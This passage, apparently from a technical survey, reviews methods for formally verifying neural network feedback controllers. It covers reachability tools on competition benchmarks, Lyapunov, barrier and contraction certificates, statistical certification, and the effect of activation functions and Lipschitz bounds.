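However, the space station result is weaker than a competition proof because Everett and colleagues computed the sets but did not use them to prove a specification. A box around 270 variables is sound even when it is much too large, so the 25 seconds show that the calculation scales, but not that the box is tight enough to be useful.

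### More control steps

CartPole has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification runs for ten seconds. A tool must therefore repeat its cycle 500 times, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. CORA completed a proof only after its developers shrank the starting range of each variable to 40 per cent of its width, which left 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, of the original volume.

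Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the bounds too loose. This is plausible because overestimates compound. If a tool overestimates the width of the set by an extra 1 per cent at each step, its bound is about 1.6 times the true width after 50 steps and about 145 times after 500. The number of steps matters more than the length of the run in seconds. Another benchmark, a cart with a rotating weight, runs for 20 seconds, but one of its controllers acts only once per second. All three tools in the table verified the version with that controller, and CROWN-Reach needed less than three seconds.

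The designer can choose the length of the control step independently of the network. A longer step means fewer cycles to verify, but the controller reacts later to disturbances.

The step count may not be the whole explanation, because CartPole also has a tight accuracy requirement. The cart's position and the pole's angle can each start up to 0.1 from zero. Between the eighth and tenth seconds, both must be within 0.001 of zero, as must the pole's rate of rotation. A bound that would easily prove the quadrotor's altitude requirement, which allows an error of 0.06, could be too loose to prove this one.

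### A specification with almost no margin

In the docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another. The plant has four state variables and linear equations, which should make it easy. The specification limits the approaching craft's speed according to its distance from the target:

√(vₓ² + vᵧ²) ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 √(x² + y²),

with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. The craft starts between 70 and 106 metres away in each of two directions, with a velocity between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s in each, and must obey the limit for 40 seconds. Both CORA and JuliaReach left this unknown.

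Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, which is the only nonlinear one in the competition. But JuliaReach proved the same specification when its developers halved the range of starting velocities, so nonlinearity alone did not prevent a proof.

A second cause seems to be the small speed margin at the start. At the nearest corner of the starting set, the craft is 99 metres from the target, where its speed limit is 0.403 m/s and its fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 m/s. The margin is only 7 millimetres per second, so a bound on speed that is 2 per cent too high will fail. If the craft coasted towards the target from that corner, it would break the limit after about 11 seconds, so the tool also has to prove that the network brakes in time. Halving the starting velocities makes the initial margin 28 times as large.

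CORA's developers report that its computed set "explodes over time" even though the simulated runs look stable. This is a more basic problem, because such growth would prevent CORA from verifying most specifications, linear or not. The network's size and the wide starting set could each contribute. The controller has two layers of 256 tanh neurons, making it one of the larger networks in the competition, and no version of the task varies only one of these factors.

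### Larger networks

The evidence on network size is better because some researchers have varied it while keeping the plant fixed. Everett and colleagues trained controllers with one to ten hidden layers of five neurons each for a plant with two state variables. Their linear method took less than 0.75 seconds on every controller. Semidefinite programming, a tighter relaxation, took more than 800 seconds on the ten-layer network, and its running time appeared to grow exponentially with depth.

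Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, trained three controllers for each of three tasks from the competition, one with half as many neurons as the competition's version, one with the same number and one with twice as many. They verified each controller with an existing method that encodes the network and plant as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

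| Task | State dimension | Control steps | Half the neurons | Same number | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 2.0 s | 2.2 s | 3.3 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 1,303 s | 1,158 s | 2,928 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 10 | 6,980 s | 5,823 s | 7,223 s |

In these tests, the plant affected verification time much more than the network's size did. Quadrupling the neurons raised the time by a factor of 2.2 at most. Changing the task from the cart to attitude control raised it by a factor of more than 2,000, even though the attitude task has half as many steps. The attitude equations multiply several state variables together, whereas the cart's contain a single sine.

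That range is narrow, and results might differ for networks a thousand times larger. But other evidence also suggests that the network is rarely the bottleneck in today's benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues point out that tools can analyse larger networks in isolation than any in the competition. CROWN-Reach computes its network bounds on a graphics processor and its Taylor models for the plant on ordinary processors. Its developers say the network part can scale to very large networks. CROWN-Reach took 11 seconds on the unicycle controller, which has 500 neurons in a single layer, and nearly an hour on the quadrotor controller, which has only 192 neurons.

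Shrinking a network may therefore do little to make it verifiable if the difficulty comes from the plant or the number of steps.

### Working from both ends

If errors accumulate with every step, a tool can run each calculation over fewer steps by starting from both ends. FABRIC, proposed by Akinwande and colleagues, computes forward from the starting states through the early control steps, and backward from the unsafe states through the late ones. The backward set over-approximates the states that might become unsafe within the remaining steps. The loop is safe if the forward set never touches the unsafe states and does not overlap the backward set at the step where the two calculations meet.

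To prove that the loop reaches a goal, the backward set must instead contain only states that are certain to reach it, and the forward set must fit inside the backward set.

The backward sets are hard to compute because the region that contains them is not known in advance. Akinwande and colleagues start with the plant's whole operating range and compute a loose set of possible predecessor states. They then use that set as the new range, which tightens the bounds on the network and the plant, and repeat the calculation until the improvement is small. For attitude control, the resulting set had about 1/3,000 the volume of the one from an earlier method and took less time to compute.

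The effect on full verification was mixed. On the unicycle, FABRIC used backward analysis for only the last three of 50 steps, yet it proved the safety requirement four to seven times faster than forward analysis alone. But FABRIC needs separate runs for the safety and goal requirements, while forward analysis can check both in one. Counting both runs, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times faster. On the easy cart task it was several times slower, and on attitude control it took about twice as long to check both requirements.

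The forward analysis used as FABRIC's baseline took Akinwande and colleagues more than 19 minutes on each unicycle controller, while the competition's tools verified a controller on a similar task in about ten seconds. The times are not directly comparable because the controllers and computers differ. Still, a gap this large suggests that FABRIC mainly speeds up a precise but slow family of methods and does not yet extend what the fastest tools can prove.

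### Storing the answer on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis avoids zonotopes and similar shapes altogether. It assigns every state a number that records how close the worst possible run from there comes to failure. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative inside the obstacle. Working backward in time from the end of the run, the method computes approximately

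V(x, t) = min{ l(x), min over e of V(x′, t + Δt) },

where e is an error in the controller's reading of the state, and x′ is where the loop would be a moment later with that error. If V is positive at the start, no permitted error can cause a collision before the deadline. The computer stores V at the points of a grid, so the safe region can have any shape.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, applied this method to a simulated rover controlled by a ReLU network with two 128-neuron layers. The rover's state is its position and heading. The position reading could be off by up to half a metre in each direction, and the heading reading by up to 0.1 radians. The network is too complicated to search exactly for the worst error, so they used alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier based on CROWN, to bound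 its output at each grid point and assumed the worst action within those bounds.

They compared the result with NNV 2.0, a tool that uses star sets for the network and zonotopes for the plant. Both methods computed the states from which the rover might hit an obstacle. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a half-second run and 3.2 times as large for a 2.5-second run. A rover restricted to provably safe states would therefore have more room to move under the grid method, with no change to its network. The comparison somewhat favours the grid method, because NNV fitted a box around its set after every step, which discards the links between variables. A tool that kept those links might have done better.

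The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Lin and colleagues used 100 points for each of the rover's three state variables, a million in total. The same spacing would need 100 million points for CartPole and 10²⁴ for the quadrotor. A numerical solution also has some error between grid points, which a strict proof would have to bound. For plants with three or four state variables, though, a grid can cover long runs without repeatedly approximating the reachable set with a simple shape.

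### What 12 benchmarks can show

A completed proof on a benchmark shows that verifying a task of that kind is feasible. CORA's quadrotor result, for example, shows that 12 nonlinear state variables are not inherently too many. A failure shows much less, because the benchmarks differ in several ways at once. CartPole has more steps than the quadrotor, but also a tighter tolerance, a different plant and a different network. Finding out which of these makes the tools fail would require varying them one at a time. Training is the only factor the competition isolates in this way, using a navigation task with two controllers of the same size.

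Settling 21 of 23 instances is also weak evidence of how often verification would succeed on controllers in real use. The participants agree on the benchmarks, and they naturally choose tasks that their tools have some chance of handling. None of the networks takes camera images as input. The developers also tune their tools to each benchmark, and the reported times exclude the hours this takes. JuliaReach, for instance, needed the starting set for the unicycle task split into 3 × 1 × 7 × 1 pieces, a division that may not suit any other task.

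The lack of progress between 2025 and 2026 is also hard to interpret. The methods may have reached a limit, or a few small teams may just have spent the year on other work. NNV, one of the five tools from 2025, did not take part in 2026, and no new tool joined.

The starting sets are often tiny too. In the unicycle task, the set spans 0.05 along each position axis, 0.01 radians in heading and 0.01 in speed. Covering a 1-by-1 square with every heading, but the same narrow range of speeds, would take about 250,000 such sets. JuliaReach takes seven seconds per set, so verifying them all would take nearly three weeks, assuming that the controller reaches its goal from every set and that each proof is as easy as the first.

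## Proving stability and safety with a certificate function

A certificate function lets a tool prove safety or stability without following the run step by step. It assigns a number to every state. If every possible control step changes that number in the right direction, the proof covers the whole run.

The best-known kind is the Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It resembles the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. Friction drains the energy at every moment, so the ball must end up at the bottom, and nobody has to calculate its path to know this. Let g(x) be the state one control step after x, with the controller's action included, and let x* be the target state. In their tutorial on the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, Li and colleagues require a function V with

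V(x*) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other state x in a set S,

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S,

where κ is a positive constant and S is a set that the closed loop never leaves. The last condition makes V lose at least the fraction κ of its value at every step. If κ is 0.1, V has fallen to about 0.5 per cent of its starting value after 50 steps, and it keeps falling. Since V is near zero only near the target, the state has to settle there. S therefore lies inside the region of attraction, which contains all the starting states from which the closed loop settles at its target.

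### A worked example with V(x) = x²

Take the one-dimensional plant from the box-method example, x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u, and give it the controller u = −x + x³. The closed loop is then

g(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x³.

Try V(x) = x². It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and after one step it becomes

V(g(x)) = x²(0.5 + 0.5x²)².

The bracket is less than 1 exactly when x lies between −1 and 1, so V falls from every state in that range except zero. For example, a state that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.66, 0.47 and 0.29, while one that starts at 1.1 moves to 1.22 and keeps growing. The true region of attraction is therefore the range between −1 and 1.

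Requiring V to decrease faster shrinks the region it can certify. If κ is 0.19, the bracket must be at most 0.9, which limits x to between −0.89 and 0.89. A smaller κ recovers almost all of the lost range.

Relaxation error again causes trouble near the target, because V decreases so little there that a tiny error in the bounds hides the decrease. Researchers usually exclude a small region around the target from the check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, note that this can give practical stability but does not prove that the state converges to the target itself.

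### Why the proof covers a sublevel set

Alpha-beta-CROWN checks inequalities over boxes, but showing that V decreases throughout a box does not prove stability. For example, a closed loop might rotate the state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step and move it 10 per cent closer. The function V(x, y) = x² + y² then falls by 19 per cent at each step. But from (1, 1), a corner of the square between −1 and 1, the next state is (0, 1.27), which is outside the square. If the tool has checked only the square, it has not shown that V keeps falling from that state.

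The disc where V is below 1 does not have this problem. It fits inside the square, and a state in the disc still has V below 1 at the next step, so it stays where the tool has checked the decrease. Such a set, containing all states where V is below some level ρ, is a sublevel set. Li and colleagues' tutorial combines the requirements into one condition on every state x in a box B:

either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B.

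The first alternative exempts states outside the sublevel set. The condition also allows the sublevel set to extend to the sides of the box, as long as no trajectory crosses them. In the example, ρ can rise from 1 to about 1.23, because V falls from 1.23 to 1 in one step.

The same argument can allow for disturbances such as gusts of wind. Suppose a disturbance can raise V by at most d per step. At the edge of the sublevel set, the controller lowers V by at least κρ per step, so the state stays inside if d is no more than κρ.

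When there are many state variables, a sublevel set that leaves out the corners of the box can miss most of its volume. The largest disc in a square fills 79 per cent of it, but the largest ball in a six-dimensional cube fills only 8 per cent, and in 12 dimensions only 0.03 per cent. Training can stretch the sublevel set towards the corners, since the set need not be round, but it has to find a V that still decreases there.

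### Barriers and contraction

Sometimes it is enough to prove that the closed loop stays safe, whether or not it settles anywhere. A barrier function h is zero or positive on the set that the state must stay in and negative outside it. For a plant moving in continuous time, the condition is

h′ ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0,

where h′ is the rate at which h changes along the motion and α is a positive constant. Well inside the set, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all, so the state cannot cross.

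For the cruise controller, the obvious candidate for a barrier is the margin in the specification, h = gap − 10 − 1.4v, where v is the following car's speed. It changes at the rate (leader's speed − v) − 1.4a, where a is the following car's acceleration. If the car is at the minimum gap and closing at 14 m/s, it must already be braking at 10 m/s², about the limit on a dry road. No controller can guarantee that braking from every state with a legal gap. A valid barrier must exclude states where the gap is still legal but it is too late to brake, so it covers fewer states than the specification allows.

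If at least one permitted action satisfies the condition in every state, h can also serve as a run-time filter on an unproved controller.

A contraction certificate proves that the distance between two trajectories of the same closed loop shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), where c is a positive constant. A learned function called a metric defines the distance. This is useful for tracking, because if one trajectory is a planned flight path, the real flight converges to it.

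### Training the controller and certificate together

No general recipe produces a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear plant, as Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, point out. Researchers therefore often represent V as a second neural network and train it alongside the controller. The standard procedure, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, is a loop:

1. Propose a controller and a V by training both networks on sampled states.
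2. Search for states where V fails to decrease, usually by following gradients towards larger violations.
3. Add those states to the training data and retrain.
4. When the search finds no more violations, run a sound verifier. If it finds a counterexample, go back to step 3.

For the training in steps 1 and 3, Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the penalty

max(0, V(g(x)) − V(x) + δ),

which is zero once V falls by at least δ. Its gradient adjusts both networks, so training can change the controller to suit the certificate as well as the reverse. They also choose forms of V that make positivity automatic. One example is

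V(x) = max(0, N(x) − N(0)) + ε‖x‖₁,

where N is any network, ε is a small positive number and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the state variables. This V is zero at zero and positive everywhere else regardless of N's weights, which leaves only the decrease to verify.

The loop tends to fail from a random start, because a random controller may make the plant unstable, and counterexamples then accumulate faster than training can remove them. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore first train their controller to copy a simple linear one. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a more ambitious first stage, based on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. The theorem describes a Lyapunov function V that stays below 1 inside the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its edge, so the current V can be used to estimate the edge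 during training. The method samples states on both sides of the estimated edge and enlarges the training box to contain the trajectories that converge. The second stage is counterexample training.

They tested the stages separately on a four-state cart balancing a pole. With counterexample training alone, no controller passed even a check on simulated trajectories. With the first stage alone, every controller passed that check, but a gradient search found violations of the Lyapunov condition for each one. With both stages, every run ended in a formal proof. The controllers trained with only the first stage may still have been stable, since the fault could lie in V, but their violations show that a controller can converge in every simulated run and still lack a valid certificate.

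### Checking the inequality

Alpha-beta-CROWN treats the controller, the plant and V as one formula and applies linear relaxation and splitting to it. It can discard a piece of the box once the bounds show either that V is at least ρ throughout the piece, or that V decreases throughout the piece and the next state stays in the box.

Continuous-time plants are harder to verify because their decrease condition multiplies the gradient of V by the plant's velocity, and linear bounds on products are loose. For their two-stage work, Li and colleagues added tighter bounds on these gradients to the verifier.

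Many earlier projects used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which use logic to search for a state that violates the condition. On six two-state test cases in the two-stage work, the SMT solver dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours, while alpha-beta-CROWN took three or four seconds. On the four-state cart, dReal returned no answer. Part of the difference is due to hardware, because SMT solvers make little use of graphics processors.

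Sum-of-squares programming avoids splitting. It proves that a polynomial is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1. This works very well for small polynomial plants, but a typical neural network is not a polynomial. The computation also grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a polynomial of degree six, the method has to find a matrix with 10 rows for two state variables and 1,771 rows for 20.

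Restricting V to polynomials can also rule out a proof entirely. Yarbrough and colleagues use the example

x′ = −x + xy,  y′ = −y,

which settles at zero from every start, although no polynomial Lyapunov function can prove this for the whole plane. They use a ReLU network for V instead. Their tool, Hyperlyve, cuts the state space into regions where V is linear, and within each region positivity needs checking only at the corners. The gradient of V is also constant there, so the plant is the only source of nonlinearity left in the decrease condition. Hyperlyve lists the regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools and proves stability for some systems that defeat other leading verifiers.

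Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that verifying such a V is co-NP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as verifying a ReLU network by itself. With a certificate, verification no longer depends on the number of control steps, but the single-step problem can still be very hard.

### What researchers have certified

The table lists recent proofs for neural controllers. The times cover verification only, except those from Ledesma Martin and Pauli and from *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026), which also include training.

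| Source | Plant | State dimension | What the proof shows | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (two-stage) | Six small test cases | 2 | Settles close to the target | 3–4 s |
| Li and colleagues (two-stage) | Cart and pole | 4 | Settles close to the target | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues (two-stage) | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Never leaves a given set | 58 hours |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum | 2 | Settles close to the target | 4 minutes |
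| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | Trajectories converge while inside a box | 11 minutes |

In the two-stage results, the main difficulty is the state dimension rather than the length of the run. The proofs cover runs of any length, whereas the competition's reachability tools could not handle 500 steps of the competition's own cart-and-pole task from its full starting set. But verification time rose from seconds with two state variables to most of a day with four. The plants and the certified regions also differ, so dimension may not account for all of the increase.

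For the six-state quadrotor, Li and colleagues checked only a thin shell of states where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. If V decreases everywhere in the shell, no trajectory that starts in the region it encloses can leave. This works like a barrier and does not prove that the quadrotor settles. For the larger region they report, their only evidence is a counterexample search that found nothing. On a 12-state quadrotor, longer searches often still found violations, and the evidence is that all of more than a million sampled trajectories converged.

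Discrete-time plants are easier to verify because the condition does not involve V's gradient. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) used alpha-beta-CROWN to verify a region of attraction for a six-state planar quadrotor in discrete time.

Among these works, Harapanahalli and colleagues handle the highest state dimension, ten. Their controller and metric are each a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The certified box extends 10 metres from the centre in each direction and covers speeds up to 5 m/s along each axis and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. For each piece of the box, they bound every entry of a ten-by-ten matrix whose properties determine whether trajectories converge. Checking every combination of upper and lower limits would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, but a theorem about such matrices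 reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

This plant is easier to verify than its ten dimensions suggest. Its only nonlinear terms involve thrust, roll and pitch, so cutting the box into 100 pieces along roll and pitch was enough. The proof is also weaker than one that establishes a region of attraction. It applies only while the trajectories, and the shortest path between them, stay in the box, and it does not show that they do. In simulation, some trajectories left the box, although the controller brought them back. The controller's commands have no upper limit, unlike a real quadrotor's.

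Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple formula for starting states that are guaranteed to stay inside the box. With their settings and a planned hover at the centre of the box, the formula covers starting errors of up to about 0.056, which is 5.6 centimetres of position or 3 degrees of tilt. A more exact calculation would cover more, but this range is far smaller than the box, which is 20 metres wide.

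Reachability still holds proofs for larger plants, such as the competition's 12-state quadrotor, but that proof covers only five seconds.

### How much the certificate leaves out

The certified region is nearly always smaller than the true region of attraction, which is rarely known. It is known for the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-state test system without a controller, because a computer can trace the closed curve that bounds it. Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, report that sum-of-squares programming certified 95 per cent of the area inside the curve.

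Work on neural controllers usually compares one method with another. On the four-state cart, the two-stage method certified a region more than 330 times as large as the best earlier method did. The methods train different controllers, so some of the improvement may come from better control. The larger region still filled less than 1 per cent of the box used for training.

The form of V also affects how large a region can be certified. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared six forms, each with a controller of 177 parameters, on a pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path. They certified an initial box, then extended it ring by ring until verification failed. The table gives the average certified area over five runs for three of the forms. The structured network limits how much V can stretch or flatten, while the quadratic form is a bowl with elliptical level curves.

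| Form of V | Pendulum | Path following |
|---|---|---|
| Structured network | 821 | 24 |
| Quadratic | 324 | 56 |
| Ordinary network | 194 | 16 |

A more flexible certificate did not reliably cover a larger area. The quadratic form, which can take the fewest shapes, covered the largest area on path following, perhaps because it behaves more predictably outside the states used for training. Tighter limits on the structured network's stretching also helped in these tests. On the pendulum, the certified area was 1,511 with the tightest limit and 232 with the loosest, although each figure comes from a single run. Ledesma Martin and Pauli warn that overly tight limits may cause training to fail.

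Even a correct controller with a suitable V can fail the conditions that a method uses. Long and colleagues illustrate this with the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u and a controller that minimises a discounted cost, where the discount factor γ sets how much weight later costs get. The closed loop is stable whenever γ is above 1/3, but a standard method for building a Lyapunov function from the controller's cost proves stability only when γ is above 0.809. At γ = 0.5, each step brings the state 28 per cent closer to zero, yet the method cannot prove stability. V(x) = x² would prove it immediately, so the failure comes entirely from the method's conditions.

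Some good policies do not suit a certificate that must fall at every step. A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing back and forth to gain momentum before it can reach the top, and it is hard to find a V that falls throughout that motion. Long and colleagues let V rise temporarily, provided that

(σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M))/M < V(x),

where x₁ to x_M are the next M states and the weights σ are non-negative and average at least 1. When they trained controllers and certificates together under this condition, the certified volume for the pendulum rose from 43 with M = 1 to 90 with M = 3. For the planar quadrotor it rose by only 10 per cent. Verification took longer, because the tool again had to bound several steps in a row.

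Long and colleagues' results for ordinary reinforcement learning are less conclusive. They fitted certificates to existing policies that swing up a pendulum and a cart-mounted pole, then tested the condition on 10,000 random states for the pendulum and one million for the cart-mounted pole. Every sampled state passed, but that does not prove the condition holds for the rest. They formally verified only the controllers they had trained together with a certificate. An operator who insists on proof would therefore have to give up the existing swing-up policies, at least until verifiers can handle them.

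### Statistical certification

Zanotta and colleagues replace the verifier with a statistical estimate. For a continuous-time plant, V must have a negative rate of change throughout the region, so their method, SCORE, estimates the highest value that rate can reach. It runs many randomised searches for this value, divides the results into blocks and keeps the maximum from each. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study record floods and similar events, predicts how such maxima are distributed. SCORE fits that distribution, estimates its upper end and accepts the region if a high-confidence limit on the estimate is below zero.

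On the Van der Pol oscillator, sum-of-squares programming certified 95 per cent of the true region, and SCORE certified 83 per cent using the same V. With a simpler V trained by Zanotta and colleagues, SCORE certified 37 per cent. The quality of the certificate therefore affected the result more here than the switch from proof to statistics did.

SCORE also handled a 500-dimensional system within ten minutes, compared with 20 dimensions for sum-of-squares programming and between two and ten for SMT solvers with neural certificates. The 500-dimensional system was linear and had no neural controller, and standard linear algebra can determine its stability directly. The result shows that the searches remain fast in high dimensions, but not that they would find a rare violation in a complicated nonlinear loop.

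The stated confidence, 99.99 per cent in the large test, also depends on the searches having explored the region thoroughly. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that a finite number of runs cannot generally confirm this, and call the result a conditional certificate. If every search misses a small area where V increases, SCORE can accept an unsafe region.

A certificate can also be probabilistic because the plant is random. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses dReal to verify a neural certificate for plants with random disturbances, and obtains a larger region of attraction than sum-of-squares programming does. The solver formally checks the certificate's conditions, and the probability describes how often the disturbances stop the plant from settling. With SCORE, the plant is deterministic, and the uncertainty is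 about whether the certificate is valid.

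## Smooth controllers

Making a controller smooth can make it easier to bound, but engineers use "smooth" for two properties. One is that the activation function curves gently everywhere, as tanh and sigmoid do, whereas ReLU has a kink at zero. The other is that the whole network has a small Lipschitz constant, so nearby states always get similar actions.

A network can be smooth without having a small Lipschitz constant, and vice versa. The one-neuron network tanh(1000x) is smooth, but its output rises from about −0.96 to 0.96 as x goes from −0.002 to 0.002. The network 0.5 max(0, x) has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.5, but it has a kink at x = 0.

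### Smooth activation functions

A smooth activation mainly helps tools that replace each neuron with a polynomial, such as those based on Taylor models. If a neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, the cubic x − x³/3 is within 0.095 of tanh x and a suitable parabola is within 0.125 of ReLU, so the two are about equally hard to enclose. If the input lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the same cubic is within 0.0000013 of tanh x, but the matching parabola for ReLU is off by up to 0.0125. Narrowing the range by a factor of ten reduces the ReLU error only by a factor of ten, because ReLU has the same kink at zero however narrow the range is.

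ReLU has the advantage of adding no error when the input range excludes zero, whereas tanh is curved everywhere. Which activation is easier to verify depends on the tool. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists two tools, Verisig 2.0 and RINO, that accept only differentiable activations and so can't analyse ReLU networks.

The 2026 tool competition seems to offer a test in TORA, a cart with a rotating weight. TORA comes with one ReLU controller and two that Sasaki and colleagues describe as having sigmoid hidden layers and a tanh output, though the competition labels these two "sigmoid" and "tanh". All three tools in the table verified all three controllers.

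| Tool | ReLU | "Sigmoid" | "Tanh" |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 65.6 s | 0.15 s | 0.12 s |
| CORA | 9.0 s | 4.7 s | 2.4 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s | 7.1 s | 5.9 s |

JuliaReach was about 500 times faster on the smooth controllers than on the ReLU controller, but the tasks were different. The ReLU controller had to keep all four state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds, acting once per second. The two smooth controllers had to bring the cart to a target region within five seconds, acting every half second. The ReLU controller's starting set was also about 400 times as large by volume.

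JuliaReach split that larger set into 240 boxes, each still bigger than the whole starting set of the other task. Its time per box per control step was 0.014 seconds for the ReLU controller and 0.015 and 0.012 seconds for the other two, so the long running time comes from the number of boxes and steps. JuliaReach's developers write that the approximation error for the ReLU controller is "hard to tame", but the kink and the large starting set could each explain that. CROWN-Reach was faster on the ReLU controller even though it also split the starting set, into 12 pieces.

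The other two controllers may not both be smooth. The figure captions for CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach label one of them "ReLU/tanh", which would mean its hidden layers have kinks.

Wang and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, testing four networks of the same size on the five-second TORA task with the same starting set, target and control step. Their tool, POLAR-Express, took 0.1 seconds on each of the two networks with ReLU hidden layers and 0.75 seconds on the sigmoid and tanh networks. It can bound the error for ReLU with one evaluation, because the largest error of its polynomial always occurs at the kink, but it has to check many points for a smooth activation. CORA was slower on ReLU, taking 8.6 seconds for the ReLU network and 2.7 and 3.7 seconds for the sigmoid and tanh ones. JuliaReach took about 20 seconds on all four, but most of this was probably start-up time, since it took nearly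 as long on almost every small benchmark in the study.

The four networks also have different weights, which could affect the times. On another of the study's benchmarks, the ReLU network met the specification and the sigmoid network did not. Still, the evidence gives no general reason to prefer smooth activations. A designer who already knows which verifier will check the controller can choose an activation that suits that verifier, probably with little loss in performance.

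### What a small Lipschitz constant gives a verifier

The second kind of smoothness limits how much the controller's action can vary over a set of states. If a network has Lipschitz constant L and every state in the set is within r of its centre, then every action is within Lr of the action at the centre. The verifier can get this bound from a single run of the network.

Zhang, Ruan and Xu, in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, extend the idea to the closed loop. They prove that over one control step of length δ, the distance between two trajectories grows by at most the factor

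(1 + L_u L_n δ) e^(L_x δ),

where L_n is the network's constant, and L_u and L_x are the largest factors by which the plant's velocity can magnify a difference in action and in state. Suppose L_u and L_x are both 1 and the control step is 0.1 seconds. A network with a constant of 20 gives a growth bound of about 160,000 over ten steps. If the constant is 2, the bound is about 17.

With a constant K for the whole closed loop, a tool can prove a specification from a finite number of runs. Let φ(a) be the final value of some state variable when the run starts at a. Between two tested starts a and b, φ can't fall below

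(φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2.

For example, suppose two tested starts are 0.5 apart, and φ is 3 at one and 4 at the other. The tool can guarantee that φ stays above 2 if K is 6, and above 2.75 if K is 3. Halving K also lets the tool space its tests twice as far apart, so with four uncertain starting numbers it needs only a sixteenth as many tests.

Zhang and colleagues built a tool on this principle, DeepNNC, which doesn't use the network's internal structure. On its slowest benchmark it took between 3.6 and 3.7 seconds whichever activation the controller used, while an older polynomial tool took between 19 minutes and almost four hours. But DeepNNC estimates K from the steepest slope between tested points, multiplied by a safety factor. If φ changes sharply between two tested points, the estimate can be too low, and the tool can report a specification as proved when it doesn't hold. The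 formula for growth over a control step avoids this risk if the designer knows a valid bound on L_n, but it usually gives much looser results.

### Building the bound into the network

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so designers use an upper bound instead. The simplest bound is the product of the spectral norms of the network's weight matrices. It holds because a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLU, tanh and sigmoid never magnify the difference between two inputs.

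This bound can be very loose, as *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) notes. Suppose the first layer doubles one number and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Together they leave both numbers unchanged, but each layer has a norm of 2, so the product of the norms is 4.

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared four ways of guaranteeing a bound:

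- Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its norm. The matrix then stretches no direction by more than 1, but it may shrink the others a lot.
- Almost-orthogonal (AOL) layers rescale the matrix so that it tends to preserve lengths in most directions.
- Cayley layers use only matrices that preserve every length exactly, as a rotation does.
- Sandwich layers place the activation between two matrices and bound the three together. A single matrix may then stretch some directions by more than 1, provided that the whole layer doesn't.

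In each case, multiplying the network by a constant γ sets the bound to γ. The formulas produce a valid layer from any numbers the training algorithm supplies, so reinforcement learning works without modification and the bound holds throughout training. Similar formulas exist for equilibrium networks, which find their hidden values by solving an equation, and for recurrent equilibrium networks, which also carry memory from one control step to the next.

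A training penalty on steep responses is easier to add but guarantees nothing about states outside the training data. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), researchers who train walking robots often use one, mainly to stop the robots from shaking.

### When the bound is too low to stabilise the plant

A gentle controller may be too weak for an unstable plant. Take

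x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + 0.1u,

where the state grows by 20 per cent per step if the controller does nothing. The controller should bring x to zero and stay there, so u(0) = 0. If its Lipschitz constant is at most 2, the action can't be larger than 2|x|. From a positive x, the next state is then at least 1.2x − 0.2x = x, so the state never gets closer to zero. The same holds on the negative side. No controller with a constant of 2 or less can stabilise this plant, however well an engineer trains it.

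The controller u = −3x stabilises the system, because the next state is 0.9x. But a tool that uses only the controller's constant, 3, must allow for an action that pushes the state away from zero, so it can guarantee only that the state grows by a factor of at most 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 per step.

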